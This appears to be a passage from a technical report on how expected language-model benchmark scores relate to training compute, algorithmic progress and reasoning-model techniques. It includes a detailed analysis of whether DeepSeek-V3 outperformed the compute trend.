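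The first factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks. Its largest weight, 0.55, is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its smallest, 0.08, is on the truthfulness test. A developer that trains heavily on mathematics will therefore raise its models' scores on this factor more than one that concentrates on truthfulness.

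Within each of the 12 families plotted, the first factor rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a family often has only three to five sizes and a line easily fits so few points. The differences between the lines matter more for a baseline. The slope is 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 but 0.13 for OPT, an earlier Meta family, so a tenfold increase in compute raised the first factor four times as much for Llama 2 as for OPT.

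These lines give a different excess for the same model. For example, a hypothetical model might be trained with 10²³ FLOP and have a first-factor score of 0.40. The score's units have no natural meaning, and weak models have negative scores.

| Reference family | Slope per tenfold compute | Expected score at 10²³ FLOP | Excess | Compute-equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.00 | none |
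| Qwen1.5 (Alibaba) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.4 times |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 3.5 times |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 7.9 times |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.53 | about 1,300 times |

The model is ordinary compared with Qwen, but compared with Falcon it looks as though its developer had eight times the compute. The BLOOM figure is not credible, because it comes from extending the line far beyond any BLOOM model, and because BLOOM's developers trained it on many languages while most of these benchmarks are in English. The order of the families also depends on the compute. Falcon's line is slightly above Llama 2's at 10²³ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP Llama 2's is well ahead, 0.64 to 0.43.

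None of these lines is a neutral baseline. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as their reference because it was the most representative and widely used open family at the time. They expressed every model's capability in "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP, the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Dividing that figure by the model's actual compute gives its compute-equivalent gap relative to Llama 2. A newer and better reference family would shrink every model's gap. One alternative, used in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), is to fit the best attainable performance at each level of compute instead of an average trend.

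The common scale makes scores more predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, then predicted the scores of stronger models. They fitted the curves mostly to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). With raw training compute as the predictor, the typical error (root mean square) was about 14 points on Persian questions and 35 points on two-digit multiplication. With the capability factors, it was about 6 and 10 points. They published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves held up well. With many more models than Wei and colleagues had, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves.

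This success does not give a better compute baseline, because the method predicts a model's performance from its scores on other benchmarks. It works for GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published, because it does not use compute. The method can show that a model's multiplication is about as good as its other scores imply, but not how good those scores should be for the money spent on training. Faults in those scores also affect its predictions. Ruan and colleagues did not account for models that had seen benchmark questions during training, or for differences in efficiency between models of one family.

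Their curves also show how much the baseline depends on prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show the steps of the reasoning, and the model writes out its own steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues had listed this technique as helping only above about 10²³ FLOP, but in Ruan and colleagues' fit for GSM8K, the benefit grows smoothly. At 10²² Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, chain of thought raises the expected score from about 2.5% to 3%, at 10²³ from 7% to 19%, and at 10²⁴ from 18% to 64%. At 10²⁴, comparing a model tested with chain of thought to a line fitted without it could therefore show an excess of 46 points that comes only from the difference in prompting.

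### The dispute over predicting single benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues could use only existing models. Laboratories planning a large model want to predict its scores from their own small training runs, but in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this works.

Developers usually fit a loss law to small runs, then fit a second curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues reported good results with this method in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text datasets. They predicted the error of two larger runs, averaged over many tasks, from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute.

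Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same data and looked at the 46 tasks one by one. They asked whether the score followed a simple curve as the loss fell:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Scores improved predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped in ways that a small model's results could not have predicted. The same models produced both Gadre and colleagues' averages and these irregular results on single tasks, a pattern Owen had found on a smaller scale.

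Small choices in testing also changed the curves. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of a second project, which had trained its own models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too close together to reveal one.

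To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text, and the choice of that text also affects how benchmark scores relate to loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on the C4 and RedPajama collections had the same curve of score against loss on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher at the same loss. On another test, CoQA, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

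Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion in December 2025. They trained models at Apple in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped the loss altogether. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Solving for Q gives e^(−A / C^α), which has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. With α of about 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log(Q), and a suitable value of A reproduces the last column of the table above. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted their data, and they do not offer a mechanism. Its match with Schaeffer and colleagues'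 formula suggests one for tests that require an exact answer of several tokens.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct fit was off by 1.5 points on average and the two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step fits often matched the small runs more closely but predicted the larger ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step, which the second amplifies.

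The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, since the studies did not ask the same thing.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing runs from earlier projects | Their own runs |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 |
| Predictor | Loss on a chosen text | Training compute |
| Tokens per parameter | Varied | Fixed at 20 in the main test |
| Training data | Several collections | One mixture of web text, code and mathematics |
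| What they checked | Whether scores follow a simple curve | How far predictions miss on larger runs |

When fitting the curves, Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. This removes the flat part of the curve, where sudden jumps begin. The omission is sensible for a laboratory whose small models already have some of the skill, but the 2-point error does not apply to a skill that no small model has yet shown. In another test, they kept the compute and the model design the same but trained on C4 alone. The curves still fitted well on eight general benchmarks, but on code and mathematics the models scored no better than chance, so there was no curve to fit.

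A laboratory can therefore hope for an error of 2 points when it predicts its own next model, with its own data and methods and less than seven times the compute. None of those conditions holds in a dispute about a rival's model. Different laboratories use different training data, which matters because, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small training runs can predict, pre-training loss tracks capability even when researchers change a model's size or design, provided they keep the data fixed.

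In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on general web text. They compared this ranking with the models' rankings on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ranking the models instead by a combination of statistics about how each one predicts the text of a worked solution raised the correlation to 0.81. Like Ruan and colleagues' factors, these statistics come from testing the finished model and do not use training compute.

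## 2024 to early 2025: how the curve shifts, and the dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The scaling laws and score curves described so far don't account for the date, although the compute needed for a given result falls every year. In 2024 researchers added the date and estimated how fast the baseline rises. Less than a year later, people argued over whether DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was too good for the compute its developer reported, and the answer depended on that rate.

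### Adding the date to a scaling law

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, 231 of which had enough information to use. Each model's loss was measured on one of three standard texts, two of them from Wikipedia.

They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that parameters and tokens both go further as methods improve. A model with N parameters and D training tokens then behaves like an older model with more of each:

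N_eff = N × e^(g × years)

D_eff = D × e^(h × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. The scaling law keeps its form, with N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D:

loss = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Applying the 6ND rule to these two quantities gives the effective compute:

effective compute = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = training compute × e^((g + h) × years)

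Effective compute is the training compute a developer would have needed at the reference date to reach the same loss. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, g is about 0.06 and h is about 0.9, which gives a halving time of roughly 8.7 months. They also refitted the formula to resampled data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Nearly all of the measured progress is on the data side, but that division is unreliable because neither rate alone is clearly different from zero, and a fit that raises one lowers the other. Only the sum of the two rates is reasonably well determined. The method also can't separate better training text from better use of the same text.

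The table shows what this means for a developer whose training budget stays the same for two years. The last two columns convert the gain into points, using Epoch AI's reported slopes of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond and 17 on the hardest MATH problems.

| Halving time | Growth in effective compute over two years | Rise in expected GPQA Diamond score | Rise in expected MATH score |
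|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months (slow end) | 3.2 times | 6 points | 9 points |
| 8.4 months (median) | 7.2 times | 10 points | 15 points |
| 4.5 months (fast end) | 40 times | 19 points | 27 points |

A model that scores 12 points above a two-year-old GPQA line would therefore be 6 points above the updated line at the slow end and 7 points below it at the fast end. The conversion also assumes that efficiency gains in predicting Wikipedia text carry over fully to answering science questions, which nobody has shown.

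Ho and colleagues also estimated the same number in several other ways. In one, they compared the compute used by three older models with the compute used by later models that matched their loss. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, so the choice of reference model changes the rate by a factor of 2.5. Pooling their ten best-fitting formulas gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. Over two years, a halving time of 1.5 months would multiply effective compute by 65,000, and one of 17.6 months would multiply it by 2.6.

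Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. They also warn that the method can't reliably estimate the rate for short periods or for single innovations. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out better fine-tuning and techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting.

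### Is the shift the same for everyone?

The formula multiplies every laboratory's compute by the same progress factor at a given date, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that it could make one published growth rate as much as nine times too high. A dated curve is closer to an average over laboratories, so a laboratory with better software can stay above it for years without hiding any compute.

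Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved performance as much as using about 7 times the compute would have (with an interval from 3 to 46), which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. For a while after such a discovery, models from the laboratories that use it will be well above a line fitted to all models.

The curve may also change slope as it shifts. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains grow with scale like this, a single multiplier for each year overstates the gains for small models and understates them for large ones. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for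 models the size of PaLM.

Even the average rate is still uncertain. Epoch AI's 2026 article estimates it at a factor of about 10 per year when post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

### What Epoch AI's plot shows

Epoch AI took the slopes of 12 and 17 points from a plot that mixes models from different dates, and newer models tend to score higher at the same compute. The table lists seven of the plotted models.

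| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% | not listed |
| DeepSeek 67B | January 2024 | 8.0 × 10²³ | 21% | not listed |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | not listed |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
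| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek's 67B model are at or below that level, which makes their scores weak evidence of how much science they know. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored only 6%, probably because it mishandled the question format.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 are the most unusual pair. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute, so with a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, it should score 16 points higher. It scores 9 points lower, so DeepSeek-V2 does 25 points better relative to GPT-4 than their compute predicts. Even at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the 11 months between the models would account for only about 9 of those points.

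A labelling problem may explain part of the 25 points. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V2 through DeepSeek's online service under the name "deepseek-chat", and its MATH table lists the later V2.5 under the same name. In DeepSeek's own tests, the original V2 scored 35.3% and V2.5 scored 41.3%. The 42% may therefore be the score of a later model, which Epoch AI estimates used almost twice the compute.

According to Epoch AI, the two Llama 70B models, released three months apart, used the same training compute. The newer one scores 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on MATH. The MATH gain is as large as the gain expected from ten times the compute, based on the MATH slope.

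Twenty models in the GPQA table have a compute estimate. Fitting a straight line to all of them by least squares gives:

expected score = 28.1 + 10.8 × log₁₀(compute / 10²⁴)

This slope is close to Epoch AI's 12, but the typical distance of a model from the line is 8 points. The slope also depends heavily on the weakest models. Without the six that used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, it drops to about 4. Adding the release date as a second variable gives a dated line:

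expected score = 28.6 + 9.8 × log₁₀(compute / 10²⁴) + 12.6 × (years since April 2024)

At equal compute, expected GPQA scores rose by about 13 points a year. Ho and colleagues' median rate would produce a rise of only about 5 points. Post-training and greater effort on the skills that benchmarks test also raise GPQA scores, and Ho and colleagues measured neither. But the 20 models cover only 13 months, and the 95% interval for the yearly rise is about 1 to 24 points.

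### DeepSeek-V3: the reported compute and cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it followed with R1, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning to V3 so that the model reasons at length before it answers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

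6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and reported using a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost comes to $5.576 million.

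Many people did not believe these numbers. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), was that Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse. The article attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 lacks many of V3's design improvements, and possibly to better data.

Epoch AI also checks the reported chip-hours against the compute. At the H800's peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, the pre-training hours could have supplied 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run therefore used about 23% of the peak, which is low for a large run. Epoch AI attributes this to the constant traffic between chips that mixture-of-experts training requires, and concludes that the harder question is why the run cost so much. If DeepSeek had processed more tokens than it reported in the same chip-hours, reaching 50%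 of peak, which would be very good, the compute would be about 2.2 times the stated figure. At 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, that accounts for less than 4 points of GPQA score.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. It predicts a training set of 13.4 trillion tokens and training compute of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 million chip-hours. Both are close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that V3 is consistent with earlier scaling laws, but its formulas predict only the compute needed to train such a model, not how well it should score.

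The $5.6 million in DeepSeek's report covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs, which usually cost much more. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. If V3's run were a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on research and development compute, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million.

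DeepSeek also used an internal version of R1 to write training examples for V3's post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours the report lists for post-training are far too few to also cover training a reasoning model, since Epoch AI puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at around $1 million. Some of V3's ability therefore comes from compute that the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure leaves out, though all of that compute went into DeepSeek's own models. In a test on V2.5, R1's examples raised the score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2% and made the answers about twice as long. DeepSeek did not publish the same comparison for GPQA.

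### Did V3 break the trend?

V3 drew little attention outside the field until the release of R1, after which Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* (2025) explains why the two models looked so strange. For years, most people had accepted that progress needed ever larger training runs, and some seriously discussed spending $100 billion on a single run by 2027. Then a company with perhaps 100 to 150 engineers came close to OpenAI's best models on a small budget. The article finds V3's low cost less mysterious than the speed of R1's development, because methods had improved a great deal since GPT-4 and it is easier to follow other labs than to lead them.

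The comparison with GPT-4 supports this, at least on compute. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 6.4 times less compute. Based on Ho and colleagues' interval, a developer could match an older model with between 2.8 and 25 times less compute after 21 months, or 5.7 times less at the median rate. A model that only equalled GPT-4 with V3's compute would therefore have been close to the trend. But V3 outperformed GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek measured 59.1% for V3 and Epoch AI measured 33% for GPT-4.

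Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that V3 was nothing unusual, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He compared V3 with newer American models, mainly Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2020 he and his team had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year, but he now guessed it was "maybe ~4x/year". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he also gave about 4x as the yearly fall in costs.

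Amodei noted that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, an equally good model should be about 3 to 4 times cheaper after that time. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by a factor he put at about 2 on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost about 8 times lower than that of the American models. He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that V3 was therefore on the trend at best, "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

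The factor of 8 comes from the top of his range. With a nine-month gap, the factor is about 5.7. The result also depends on a rate he called a guess and a price he declined to state. The table keeps his factor of 2 and a 12-month gap, and shows what Sonnet would need to have cost for V3 to be exactly on trend.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | V3 should be cheaper by | Cost of Sonnet that puts V3 on trend |
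|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68 times | 3.4 times | $19 million |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | $20 million |
| Ho and colleagues, median | 2.7 times | 5.4 times | $30 million |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 4 times | 8 times | $45 million |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3 times | 12.7 times | $71 million |

If Sonnet cost more than the figure in the last column, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts. Most of the figures in that column are consistent with "a few $10M's", so outsiders can't tell from Amodei's essay whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts. Ho and colleagues' rates are also measured in FLOP, while Amodei's argument is about dollars, and cheaper chips would raise the expected saving somewhat.

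The factor of 2 is no more certain. In DeepSeek's own tests, Sonnet scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond and V3 scored 59.1%. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to a factor of about 3 against V3. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, V3 scored 39.2% and Sonnet 16.0%, so the factor would favour V3. Amodei acknowledged that scaling-curve numbers are crude averages and that models have different strengths.

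Amodei had an interest in showing that DeepSeek's result was ordinary, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter export controls, which are easier to defend if the result was ordinary. He still accepted DeepSeek's reported cost, while noting that outsiders can verify the size of V3 but not the number of tokens it was trained on. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth on the order of $1 billion. If so, the company's total spending would not be vastly different from that of the American laboratories, whatever one training run had cost.

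### V3's excess over two baselines

Amodei's trend is based on models whose training compute is not public. Epoch AI's table has public compute estimates for 20 models, not including V3, so it can serve as an independent baseline. At V3's training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the expected GPQA Diamond score on the undated line is 34%. V3 scored 59.1%, 25 points higher.

The average release date of the 20 models is the beginning of April 2024, almost nine months before V3. One way to adjust the baseline for this gap is to multiply V3's compute by nine months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rates, though they warned against using their method over such short periods. The other is to use the yearly rise fitted to the 20 models.

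| Baseline | Expected score | V3's excess |
|---|---|---|
| Undated line | 34% | 25 points |
| Dated, compute halves every 14.3 months | 36% | 23 points |
| Dated, every 8.4 months | 37% | 22 points |
| Dated, every 4.5 months | 40% | 19 points |
| Dated, yearly rise fitted to the 20 models | 43% | 16 points |

Adding the date to the baseline removes 2 to 9 points of V3's excess, but V3 remains well above every version. Models typically miss the undated line by about 8 points and the fitted dated line by about 7, so V3 is two to three times as far from the baseline as a typical model. The yearly rise in the fitted line is uncertain, and across its interval V3's excess over that line could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 points.

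Hidden chips are a poor explanation for an excess of this size. The undated line is so flat that 25 points correspond to about 220 times the reported compute, which would have taken DeepSeek's cluster more than 30 years to supply. If all 50,000 of the rumoured chips had worked on V3 for the same 54 days at the same speed, they would have supplied about 24 times the reported compute. That would raise the expected score by 15 points, leaving an excess of 10.

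V3's excess over the fitted dated line may be partly due to who ran the test. DeepSeek's results agree with Epoch AI's to within a point for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, but for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek measured 65.0% and Epoch AI measured 58%. If Epoch AI's set-up had also given V3 a score 7 points lower, the excess would be 9 points, not much more than the typical miss.

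The choice of comparison models matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, six months before V3, but it can't affect the trend line because Anthropic has not published its training compute. V3 looks exceptional among models with published compute. Outsiders can only guess how efficient the leading American models are, but Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind them, and Amodei placed V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

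## Since late 2024: reasoning models and which compute to count

The baselines so far place a model on the horizontal axis by the compute used in its final pre-training run. For years that run accounted for nearly all the compute that went into a released model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until developers began to build reasoning models. These models, like R1, work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's tests it scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from, scored 49%.

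Both models have the same pre-training compute, so it explains none of the 21-point difference between them. An axis that explains more has to include other kinds of compute, and analysts disagree about which ones.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In the reinforcement learning (RL) that produces reasoning models, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip) on measuring how the results improve with compute. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems, and fitted an S-curve:

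pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL starts, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is then about 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and just under 60% at a hundred times.

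Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. They extrapolated to only twice the compute, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from pre-training compute over a factor of 6.7. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds extrapolation reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with larger errors in programming and planning.

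The ceiling, A, depends on the method. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher precision. If their curve is right, a laboratory that misses this fix cannot make up the difference with more RL compute.

Few developers publish how much RL compute they use. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75%, for R1-Zero, a closely related DeepSeek model. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because an H800 chip running at peak speed for 100,000 hours performs only 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The difference hardly matters for the baseline. The dated line fitted to Epoch AI's 20 models rises 9.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, so even 20% more compute raises the expected GPQA score by only 0.8 points.

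Early RL compute therefore brought far larger gains than the same number of FLOP in pre-training, and adding the two together hides this. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that this advantage could not last. From the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that 100 times the RL compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Such increases added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny share of it. If the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to its successor o3 took the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, the total grew by only about 9%. But judging by a chart from xAI, RL for its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, used about as much compute as pre-training. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

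Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling. Ord's slopes do come from a few charts by one company, on one kind of test.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show how a baseline shifts when a laboratory moves effort from pre-training to RL. Each whole-number generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year.

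The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is rough. Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI explains the reversal with a round-number example in which a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. The new RL techniques cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold, to $20 million, so with the same post-training the total falls by a factor of about 9. On a baseline built from older models, the cheaper model would have a compute-equivalent gap of about 9, even though its developer had not copied anyone or hidden any chips.

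OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests it probably did not, because RL experiments take longer and cost more on a large model, good problems for RL take time to design, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming.

GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, which makes it look unusually efficient. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Counting total development compute removes some or all of GPT-5's apparent efficiency.

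### Inference compute and the test set-up

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer. Counts of training compute don't include it, but reasoning models use it to get higher scores.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the gain by fitting an S-curve of scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 at its high-effort setting on GPQA Diamond, though o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. The dated line from the 20 models is much flatter, so on that line a 21-point gain like o1-preview's, which is nearly the same improvement, corresponds to about 140 times the compute.

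Part of the gain comes from RL and part from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI compared both versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 is the older model plus reasoning training. It found that RL and longer answers contributed about equally. But 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training also comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20.

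Ord attributes most of the improvement to inference. In his reading, the older Sonnet scores only slightly below the newer one's trend at the same answer length, and RL mainly let the model make good use of answers about 30 times as long. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in RL compute gives about half that gain, the same as about a threefold increase in inference compute. The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute the gain to RL or to inference, since the longer answers help only after the RL training.

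Ord also cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. If that holds at smaller scales, inference can go on the same axis:

training-equivalent compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^(2/3)

Using 30 times the tokens is then equivalent to about 10 times the training compute, close to the factor of 9 that Epoch AI found for o1. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because one of the two estimates comes from board games and the factor of 30 comes from a different company's model.

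Inference compute also varies within a single model. Testers can set the token budget for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, and Epoch AI found that larger budgets tended to produce larger compute-equivalent gaps. Training compute is the same at every budget, so a baseline built on it predicts the same score each time, and the residual depends on the budget the tester chose.

At Ord's slope for AIME, tripling the tokens adds about 14 points. Other details of the test also matter. DeepSeek's and Epoch AI's results for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 7 points.

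### Experiments and failed runs

Before the final run, a laboratory trains small models to test ideas, generates artificial training data and sometimes trains large models that it never releases. The final-run shares used earlier to estimate DeepSeek's spending come from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research and development compute from the companies' filings for their Hong Kong stock listings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP, the likely speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

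| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also warn that the figures measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

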